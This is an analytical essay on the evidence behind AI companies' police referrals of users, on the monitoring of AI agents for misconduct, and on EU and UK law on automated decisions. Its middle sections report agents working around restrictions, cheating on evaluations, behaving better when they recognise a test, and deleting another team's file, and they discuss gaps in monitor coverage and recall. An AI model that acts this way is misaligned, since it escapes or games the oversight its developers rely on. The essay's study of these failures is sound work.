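A ban and a police report need different evidence. A reviewer can usually tell from the messages whether a user broke the rules. A police report depends on a prediction about what the user will do offline, and the messages may contain little evidence of that. Staff can therefore be right to ban somebody and, given what they know, right not to report them. A mistaken ban is also easier to correct, because OpenAI can restore an account on appeal but can't undo a police visit.

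The public description leaves open who makes the final decision to call the police. In 2025 OpenAI said that it might do so if "human reviewers" found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" (quoted by Al-Sibai in the magazine Futurism). Many people were furious that the company would report private chats at all. Within a year, it was also criticized for failing to report chats.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

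On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded at least 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a rural town in British Columbia. Most of the victims were at the secondary school. The attacker then died, apparently by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. An automated system detected the account in June 2025. Staff then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but didn't refer it to the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

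The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to. OpenAI told the newspaper that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that needless police involvement can cause them and their families.

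The automated system worked as triage. It picked one account out of hundreds of millions and brought it to staff who took it seriously enough to argue about it. A more accurate classifier would only have brought the same messages to the same staff. The dispute is about what the staff decided next and what standard they used.

Lawsuits describe that decision more harshly. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), complaints from September 2026 allege that OpenAI's investigations team found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the recommendation. They also allege that the head of that team and chief executive Sam Altman approve decisions about police referrals. If so, the investigators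 thought the case met the standard, but people with the company's reputation to protect made the decision.

No court has ruled on these allegations, and accounts of the staff's views differ. The Journal reports that some of the dozen employees wanted to contact the police. According to a civil claim quoted in Global News, about 12 employees saw an imminent risk and recommended contacting them. The leaders' refusal is much harder to explain if the staff all agreed than if they were split, since a split would mean the case was probably a hard one.

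OpenAI's system for catching banned users who open new accounts did fail, because it missed the attacker's second account. O'Leary says OpenAI found that account only after the attacker's name became public. The ban therefore didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT, and it didn't involve telling anyone outside the company.

Altman apologised in April for the failure to report the account. In September the Government of British Columbia (2026) said it was exploring legal action over what it called "explicit, flagged threats". OpenAI gave a very different description, saying that it saw no credible and imminent planning. The messages would be better evidence than either description.

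### A more flexible standard

OpenAI had loosened its standard by the time of the letter. O'Leary writes that the company had begun working with mental health, behavioural and police experts "several months ago", which suggests that the change began before the shooting. The new criteria account for users who pose an imminent risk without mentioning a target, means or time in the chat.

The new standard keeps the key words "imminent" and "credible" but changes the evidence that staff can accept. OpenAI looked for planning under the old standard and didn't find it. A reviewer can now infer a risk from other signs, such as a growing fixation on violence, even if the user never sets out a plan. This fits the way people talk, since few would give a chatbot a date and an address. It also leaves more to each reviewer's judgement, so two reviewers are more likely to disagree about the same conversation.

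O'Leary says that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company found it today. This is hard to verify, because anyone at the company who reread the messages after the attack knew what the user had gone on to do. The claim would be more convincing if reviewers who had never heard of the case had picked it out from similar ones.

The letter also promises direct contacts with Canadian police and regular checks on the thresholds that OpenAI's software uses to detect possible violence. Lowering those thresholds would send more conversations to reviewers and might catch someone the software now misses. It wouldn't have helped with the account OpenAI banned in June 2025, because that account had already reached reviewers.

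OpenAI is also adding milder consequences. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after this happens several times. Parents with linked accounts already get an alert when OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and the company is working on a similar alert for pauses. If nobody reads the chats first, a few automatically ended chats could lead to a paused account and, for a teenager, a worrying alert to a parent.

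### What 200 referrals can show

OpenAI counted over 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so we can't tell whether the looser standard led to more referrals. OpenAI also didn't say how many users or conversations the total involved, which countries they were in, or how many referrals led to an arrest.

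OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it links to news reports of two cases. In one, a Brazilian farmer is accused of discussing with ChatGPT his plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty, and complains that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

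The referral in this case may have protected a child. But the person was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, which must have begun in June, so the referral can't be one of those OpenAI counted for July to September. The other case is about cyberstalking in Florida. We can infer very little about the other referrals from two examples, one of them from an earlier quarter.

To judge the total, outsiders would need to know how many conversations the software flagged and how many cases staff reviewed. If staff reviewed 400 cases, they reported half, but if they reviewed 40,000, they reported one in 200. Reporting half could mean that the software sends reviewers mostly serious cases, or that reviewers call the police too readily. To tell which, outsiders would also need to know how many of the reported cases turned out to involve a real danger.

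A high success rate could mean that OpenAI's standard for referring cases is too strict. If police found a real plan in 150 of 200 cases, many cases just short of the standard would probably also be worth reporting. If they found a plan in only two, 198 people would have had needless attention from the police, though many would accept that to stop two massacres. The most useful figure would be the share of real plans among cases that OpenAI refers now but wouldn't have referred under the old standard, and that can't be calculated from the average over all 200.

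It is also hard to tell whether a referral was right. Police who find no weapon may have visited a harmless person, or frightened a dangerous one into giving up. An arrest doesn't prove the referral was right either, because in some places the threatening message is itself a crime.

OpenAI already publishes half-yearly counts of other kinds of report. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children for January to June 2026, far more than 200 a quarter. A reviewer can often confirm child abuse material by looking at it but has to guess about the future when assessing a threat, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI neglects violence.

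OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and a new one every six months. It says the report will explain how the company detects and investigates violence, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't listed the figures it will include or committed to giving referrals by country or the number of bans.

### Anthropic's reports

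Three reports to the police by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, became public between September and December 2026. They may not be typical, since nobody outside the company knows how many others it made.

The earliest case dates from August. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that a user told Claude on a Friday afternoon that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic contacted San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man told The San Francisco Standard that he had been joking, and police had not arrested him by 4 September. Anthropic said its safeguards process had worked "as intended".

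In September a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, as described in *You are never truly anonymous* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic monitors for key phrases and possible threats, and these messages were severe enough to go to a human review team, which reported them. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that the company judged the threat credible after an employee read it. Deputies arrested the woman at home. The sheriff says she described using AI like a "diary".

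She faces a felony charge under a state law against written threats of a mass shooting or terrorism. A conviction would establish that she made a criminal threat, but not that she would have carried it out, so it wouldn't show whether Anthropic prevented an attack.

The third case began on 24 November, when a man in South Korea, annoyed by Claude's answers, threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Kim's *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (2026) reports that Anthropic passed the message and the user's details to the FBI, which asked Korean police for help. Officers went to his flat on 2 December while a tactical unit stood by. He said he had been angry and had sworn at the chatbot as a joke. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that police found nothing hazardous and closed the case.

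The San Francisco police heard nothing for more than three days, and the Korean officers arrived after eight days. Somebody about to attack would have had time to do it. Either the companies and police need to move much faster, or these cases were not as urgent as the word "imminent" suggests.

Less is known about Anthropic's standard than about OpenAI's. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share data when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The quoted wording covers property damage and doesn't require the harm to be imminent. The policy permits the company to call the police but doesn't specify when it will. Brinsa, a technology commentator, doesn't argue that Anthropic should have stayed silent in San Francisco or Florida, but complains that its policies don't explain who makes the decision, how quickly,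 or against what threshold.

In two of the three cases, Anthropic or its staff were the target. The company had good reason to be careful, because days after the August messages, guards stopped a man in its lobby who said an executive would be killed. But a company isn't a neutral judge of how serious a threat against itself is.

Boguslaw's article in The American Prospect criticizes Anthropic's approach as "pre-crime" policing. He cites the Standard's report that the company refused to show San Francisco police the messages because of an internal policy. Withholding them may protect the user's privacy, but the police then have only the company's account of what he said. They can't easily treat the report as a lead and check for themselves whether he was joking. The Brazilian lawyer's complaint about the missing replies raises a similar problem.

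### Where the standard belongs

People who want a lower standard can point out that a chatbot company has only some of the relevant information. In Tumbler Ridge, local police had visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (TechCrunch, 2026) reports that the attacker had also made a game on Roblox, a gaming platform, that simulated a mass shooting. A conversation that looks ambiguous to OpenAI might alarm an officer who knows these facts.

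Suppose a reviewer gives a user a 1% chance of attacking someone. Police know that officers recently took guns from the user's home, which we'll assume is 20 times as common among people who go on to attack as among others who write similar messages. That information raises the chance to about 17%. This is a strong reason to report some cases that wouldn't justify an arrest, or even a visit, based on the chat alone. But it doesn't show that a report would have prevented this shooting, because police already knew about the guns and we can't tell what they would have done with one more warning.

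The case against a lower standard is that most of the extra reports would probably be about people who were venting, writing fiction or unwell, because real plans are rare. A visit from armed officers can frighten a family and can go badly wrong if the person is in a mental health crisis. People who use a chatbot as a diary may also stop confiding in it, or move to a service that nobody monitors. If companies send police thousands of weak reports, officers will have to do their own triage and may miss the serious ones.

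How much these harms matter depends partly on what the police do. A low standard for reporting is easier to defend if police start by quietly checking records than if they start by sending a tactical unit. Suppose an attack is 10,000 times as bad as a needless visit, and a visit would stop one real attacker in ten. Under the cost rule for thresholds, a company should report anyone with at least about a 0.1% chance of attacking. At that level of risk, police would make about 10,000 visits to prevent one attack. Someone who finds this unacceptable either thinks needless visits do more harm than the example assumes, or doubts that visits would stop one attacker in ten.

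Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, says each company currently chooses its own standard for reporting to police. In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), she says that Canada could require companies to notify police of threats but that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable". The Canadian government's Bill C-34 would go less far, requiring companies to disclose their criteria and processes for contacting police, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but objected that it doesn't require companies to report violent content.

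The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that the bill would already lead to too many reports, because unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of worldwide revenue would push companies to monitor more chats and pass more of them to police. This is plausible if the law punishes only missed warnings, because companies would then report more to avoid blame, much as individual reviewers do. A duty to publish criteria seems less likely to have that effect than a duty to report.

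### What one case can't settle

Whether OpenAI's standard for reporting conversations to the police was too high depends on how many other conversations looked as worrying in 2025 as the Tumbler Ridge messages. OpenAI had those messages, some of its staff were alarmed, and eight people died, but one case isn't enough to judge the standard.

Suppose there were 1,000 others, and none of them hurt anyone. With a standard low enough to report the attacker, OpenAI would also have reported the other 1,000. If there were only four others, it would have made five reports in all. Almost everyone would accept five reports for a chance to prevent the shooting, but 1,001 would be harder to accept. The attacker's messages could be the same in both situations, so nobody can tell from them which one OpenAI faced.

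The same objection applies to the Korean case. A pointless visit to one angry man doesn't show that Anthropic's standard is too low, because we don't know how many other people it reported or whether any of them were dangerous.

The best reply to this argument is that some OpenAI employees raised the alarm in June 2025, long before the attack, so their warning deserves more weight than criticism made with hindsight. Still, its value depends on how often employees gave similar warnings about users who turned out to be harmless. Leaders should have listened if employees urged them to call the police about only three users that year and one became a mass killer, but the decision not to call is easier to understand if employees gave 500 such warnings.

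OpenAI could count those warnings from its own records, if it kept them. Finding out what happened to the users would be harder. A company hears about the rare person who commits an attack that makes the news, but it usually learns nothing about someone it banned and didn't report. That person may have been harmless, or may have hurt somebody without anyone connecting it to the chat.

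## Monitoring AI agents and test transcripts

AI developers and testers also use scores to look for misconduct by AI models. An agent that writes software or takes a test leaves a log, or transcript, of what it read, wrote and did. The verdict is a claim about the model, such as "this model cheats" or "this model is safe". A mistaken verdict can lead a company to release a dangerous model or hold back a harmless one.

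A single confirmed case is more informative about a model than about a group of people. A company may run the same model in millions of sessions, so one confirmed act of sabotage suggests that every copy could do the same in similar circumstances, though it doesn't show how often they would.

### How one model reviews another's log

People don't have time to read most of these logs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes an analysis of 6,390 safety-test transcripts, which are often dozens of pages long. If each were 20 pages and each page took two minutes, one person would need more than two years of full-time work to read them all.

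Evaluators therefore give each log to a second language model. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, does this. The reviewing model receives the log, the intended solution, the agent's result and a list of known ways to cheat on the task, with examples of what counts as cheating and what doesn't. For each suspected instance, it returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. Three models review each log, and the Center combines their scores.

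People can then start with the highest-scoring logs and go straight to the suspicious messages. This makes a flag quick to confirm or dismiss.

### OpenAI's coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents, which can use some internal systems and may try to alter the safeguards around them. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking. It examines an agent's actions and written reasoning within 30 minutes of a session's end, then assigns the session a category and a severity. Staff see only the sessions that look problematic.

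The monitor processed tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 raised moderate alerts, or one in 20,000 if there were 20 million sessions. The alerts averaged about seven a day, few enough for staff to investigate each one properly. No real session reached the top level, which is for serious misconduct such as scheming, where an agent pursues hidden aims of its own.

Many of the 1,000 alerts came from employees who provoked bad behaviour to test the system, and Tarre gives no figure for how many of the others staff upheld, so the total isn't a count of misbehaving agents. Individual alerts were still useful. One led staff to a log, which they had to read to find the cause: an instruction that had encouraged an agent to keep working around a restriction. They rewrote the instruction, and similar incidents became less common, though they didn't stop.

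### What an absence of alerts can show

OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet measure with confidence how many cases its monitor missed in ordinary use, so the lack of top-level alerts doesn't show that its agents never scheme.

Suppose that the monitor catches each true case with probability *r*, independently of the others. If there were *k* true cases, the chance of no alerts would be

$$(1-r)^k$$

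The table gives the largest number of true cases that would leave at least a 5% chance of no alerts.

| Monitor's recall | True cases compatible with no alerts |
|---:|---:|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

Even 298 cases would be very few among tens of millions of sessions. The lack of alerts is therefore good evidence against frequent scheming, unless recall is extremely low. It is much weaker evidence against rare scheming, and even one act of sabotage could do serious harm.

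The assumption of independence is also optimistic. The sessions involve a limited number of models, so if the monitor misses one kind of misconduct once, it may miss it every time. Recall for that kind of misconduct could be zero, in which case another million sessions without an alert would provide no evidence about whether it occurs.

OpenAI had some evidence about the monitor's recall. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had independently reported. But if there were ten such reports, catching them all would be compatible with a recall as low as 74%, and employees probably report the misconduct that is easiest to notice. The monitor also performed perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI noted that the test was easier than real use in several ways.

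A monitor can't flag sessions it never receives. In March OpenAI estimated that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe a later external check of the system as it stood on and before 21 July 2026. The check was done by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR estimated that the monitoring covered roughly 75–94% of internal agent traffic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

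The two figures may not be comparable, because OpenAI's was for coding agents in March and METR's was for agent traffic more generally. A gap as large as METR estimated would still matter, because a monitor that covers 85% of traffic and catches half of the true cases in it has an overall recall of about 43%, assuming misconduct is equally common in the uncovered traffic. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the check, which didn't measure the expanded version's coverage.

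A fall in alerts can also mislead if developers use a monitor's verdicts to penalise a model during training. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains that a monitor that was useful at the start of such training may later become unable to detect cheating.

### OpenAI's monitoring by November 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that pre-deployment tests hadn't captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. OpenAI then added a monitor that checks the whole session, because a series of steps can be unacceptable even when each one looks harmless.

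The new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it is a false alarm. Because the automatic pause does little harm, a low threshold makes sense. OpenAI started cautiously and has since tuned the system to interrupt people less often. The company says this hasn't weakened the safeguards, but each change could lower recall and needs a new test.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and the company considered all the remaining misses minor. This is useful evidence about familiar problems, but it can't show how well the monitor detects misconduct of a kind nobody has recorded.

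OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers the system had by late October: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. An activation probe is a classifier that examines activity inside a model as it runs. According to *Rogue AI agents*, OpenAI's classifiers check this activity at every token (a small piece of text) and escalate concerning signals.

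Using several layers saves work, but their misses can add up. If each of four layers received only what the previous one had escalated, and each passed on 90% of the true cases that reached it, about 66% of all true cases would reach a person. OpenAI also audits current traffic, which can reveal these misses if the audits include sessions that no layer flagged.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, presents monitoring as one of several protections, alongside training models to behave well, isolating them in closed computing environments, and blocking certain actions. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains models without internet access and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Automatic action is sensible here because a false alarm only delays the job, and staff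 can check whether a connection took place much more easily than they can check a suspicion of scheming.

OpenAI has also started to let outsiders examine its claims. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first groups to evaluate OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes monitoring as one of three sources of evidence, along with fixed tests and adversarial audits, each with its own shortcomings.

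### How far people checked the Center's detections

The Center ran its three reviewing models over logs from its past tests and reported detections whose average confidence was at least 5. Scores of 7, 7 and 1 would qualify, but scores of 10, 2 and 2 would not. A language model's stated confidence isn't necessarily calibrated, so an average of 5 doesn't mean a 50% chance of cheating.

People checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported, so readers can reasonably treat these cases as findings. They confirmed, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-5 had found the answer to a hacking puzzle in an online write-up. CAISI doesn't say that people checked the unsuccessful attempts to cheat, which its reviewing models detected much more often. It acknowledges that these models may have missed some cheating, and says that its figures aren't "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

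The small numbers justify that caution. On 498 software-repair tasks, the Center found two cases in which OpenAI's o3 looked up a later version of the code to see how someone else had fixed the problem, and none for the other models. But if o3 and one other model were equally likely to do this, both cases would come from the same model half the time.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the Center started with "overzealous" reviewing models, then used human checks to reduce false alarms. This approach suits triage, where a false alarm does little harm. The reviewing models became more reliable once they had the intended solutions.

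Clearer rules for the tested models also reduced false alarms. One old instruction barred agents from looking up "any additional information" about a software flaw, even though the Center considered downloading the source code legitimate. An agent could therefore break the rule by doing what a human expert would do.

The Center suggests that people could find and discard the affected runs if cheating is rare, and that a judge model could automatically mark them as failures if it is common. Automatic marking turns the judge's score into a verdict. It may be the only practical choice for a large test, but wrong flags would lower the measured ability of models that did not cheat. The Center recommends keeping the labels from human review, which testers could use to estimate how often the judge flags runs wrongly. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a later paper,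 written with the UK institute and others, on how to build and validate such tools.

### Petri, from a reading list to a ranking

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source testing tool, in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language. An "auditor" model then plays the users and simulates the tools, and the model under test responds. A judge model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or sycophancy (excessive agreement with a user). Anthropic says these scores help researchers find and read the most concerning transcripts.

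For example, in Petri's whistleblowing tests, several models tried to report wrongdoing at fictional companies. Anthropic's researchers then changed the scenarios one feature at a time to find out what affected this behavior, which a high score alone could not have explained. Models tried to report much less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, but some reported a company even when its supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy.

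Anthropic also used the scores to compare models. It had already used automated auditors in its published assessments of Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in a direct comparison of models with OpenAI. When it released Petri, it published average scores across 111 scenarios for models from several companies. It called Sonnet 4.5 the "lowest-risk frontier model" on the overall measure, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Anthropic has since used Petri to assess every new Claude model, and the UK AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

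Anthropic called the original comparison "very provisional and extremely valuable". It warned that 111 scenarios leave out many unusual cases, that AI auditors have limits, and that numbers can't fully capture a model's behaviour. But it argued that progress is difficult on problems nobody can measure, and that even coarse measures help researchers decide where to work. Building tests by hand is slow, and Anthropic pointed out that researchers who can test only a few behaviours will probably miss much of what matters.

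This is a convincing case for measuring early, because a company that waited for a perfect test might first hear about a problem from its users. But the argument mostly supports using scores to choose what to investigate. It is much weaker support for ranking competing companies' models, especially when the company that built the test comes first.

### What a comparison between models needs

To help with triage, a judge model only has to place the worse transcripts near the top. To compare models fairly, it must also be equally strict with all of them. Suppose two models each deceive users in 10% of conversations. The judge catches 90% of the first model's deceptions but only 60% of the second's, because the second model's are subtler. The measured rates are 9% and 6%, so the second model appears to deceive users a third less often than the first.

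Evaluators could check for this by having people label a random sample of each model's transcripts, including low-scoring ones, without knowing the model or the score. They could then compare the judge's errors across models. They would also need enough scenarios. If a model misbehaved in 15% of 111 conversations, the margin of error from chance alone would be about seven percentage points either way. Using the same scenarios for every model may narrow the margin for comparisons, but a slight lead would still be weak evidence that one model behaves better than another.

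A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic said that Sonnet 4.5's tendency to speculate about being tested complicated comparisons. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which it calls very tentative. When a sentence was added explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%.

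Petri's third version has an add-on that makes tests more realistic by using a model's real instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic has handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see its results as neutral. This reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't make Petri's judge more accurate.

The verdict can also depend on how the tester words the rules. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that a chess game would test "your ability", and Astra used a chess program in all 20 runs. When Hoang defined the phrase as relying on its own thinking, Astra used the program in none of five runs. The first result therefore partly reflects how Astra interpreted an unclear instruction, although its failure to mention the program in its final answers is harder to excuse.

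### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests that covers 20 models. The tracker defines a model's cheating rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

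| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was using. Some of these cases call for judgement, so it matters who or what grades them. The tracker's front page doesn't name who or what decides that a run counts as cheating, and refers readers to a separate page for its methods. Before relying on small differences between agents, a buyer should find out whether a person or a model graded the runs, and how often people checked the grades.

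Human checks can also go wrong. When a grader flagged some of Fable 5.2's runs on a different benchmark, peralice skimmed them and assumed the grader was faulty, because the model's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the explanations didn't match the model's code.

Small differences in the tracker may also come from very few runs. According to Faisal, Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. If each scenario had only one variant, there would be 125 runs, and each run would count for 0.8%. The 4.1% figure isn't a multiple of 0.8%, so the test probably included more runs than that, but Astra's rate may still depend on only a few of them.

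The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large for a few misjudged runs to explain. But a cheating rate depends on the test as well as the model. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied on Gray Swan's test, while on peralice's benchmark Fable cheated about 10% of the time and Opus about 30%. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) says the tracker's results show that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is a fair summary of the results on Gray Swan's scenarios, but a company choosing an agent should also test it on the company's own work.

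A simple verdict, such as whether a model has ever cheated, can hide even large differences between models. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found cheating by all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks. This kind of verdict depends heavily on the number of test runs. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs has about a 63% chance of cheating at least once in 125 runs, and a 98% chance in 500. With enough runs, Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash would both count as models that cheat, although Gemini's rate on Gray Swan's test was almost 80 times as high as Astra's.

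## When the law treats a score as a decision

Data protection law protects people, so wrongly labeling an AI model a cheat doesn't break it, but closing someone's account because of a score might. That often depends on whether a person made the decision or it was automated, and lawmakers and courts differ on when a decision counts as automated.

In the European Union the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging human behaviour by automated means alone. Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's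 explicit consent.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

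The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR doesn't define "decision". The court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a credit score, partly because, according to the regulation's preamble, a decision "may include a measure". The automation condition was easy to meet because software calculated the score.

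The effect on OQ was harder to establish, because SCHUFA hadn't refused her anything. The court relied on a finding by the German court that had referred the case that, when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, a score that was too low led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The score therefore affected people significantly, even though the bank issued the refusal.

The court also considered what would happen if the score counted only as preparation, as SCHUFA argued. SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision, so OQ couldn't demand that it explain one. She could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank generally couldn't give one because it wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

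The court concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Article 22 then prohibits producing the score unless an exception applies, even if the person affected never objects.

A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, points out that the result depended on a factual finding about what banks did. The same SCHUFA score could be a decision at a bank that nearly always follows it, but not at one that weighs it against income and savings. SCHUFA can't tell from its own software whether a score is a decision.

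A score can meet this test without causing most refusals. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for loans and 100 of them have low scores. The bank refuses 97 of those 100, and refuses 200 of the other 900 because their incomes are too low. Low scores account for only about a third of the refusals, but a low score almost always leads to refusal.

The judgment leaves open how to distinguish a bank that follows a score from one that checks it and usually agrees. Both could refuse 97 of the 100, just as a low override rate can mean either a good score or inattentive reviewers. The judgment also leaves open how far its reasoning extends to a company that produces its own scores. The court was worried about cases where one company knows how the score works and another makes the decision. A chat service that does both doesn't raise that problem, although it could still try to avoid Article 22 by adding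 a reviewer who approves everything.

### The right to an explanation

People subject to automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what that means in a case where an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision.

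Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises the company's duty as explaining the procedure and principles. The company doesn't have to hand over its algorithm. As Rijo explains, a company that wants to protect a trade secret must put its claim to the data protection authority or a court rather than refuse to answer. In May 2025 an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

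A banned chat user who is told only that "our systems detected a violation" doesn't have enough information to challenge the decision. But the strongest right to an explanation covers decisions that fall under Article 22. If the chat service can show that a person made the decision, it may have to explain much less to the user, so it has a reason to describe even a hurried click as human judgement.

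### Uber's suspended drivers

The Dutch data protection authority applied Article 22 to account suspensions in 2026, when it fined Uber nearly €825 million. *Automated decisions*, from the French regulator CNIL, which worked with the Dutch authority on the case, explains that Uber had temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. The Dutch authority considered these deactivations automated decisions because no human had intervened. It took the same view when Uber deactivated accounts, some permanently, for low customer ratings.

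Uber disputes the fine, arguing that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*. If the authority's view stands, a company can't avoid Article 22 merely by calling a suspension temporary. The case doesn't settle how Article 22 applies when a person reviews the decision for only a few seconds.

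### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it in February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of software to evaluate someone's behaviour, reliability or other personal characteristics.

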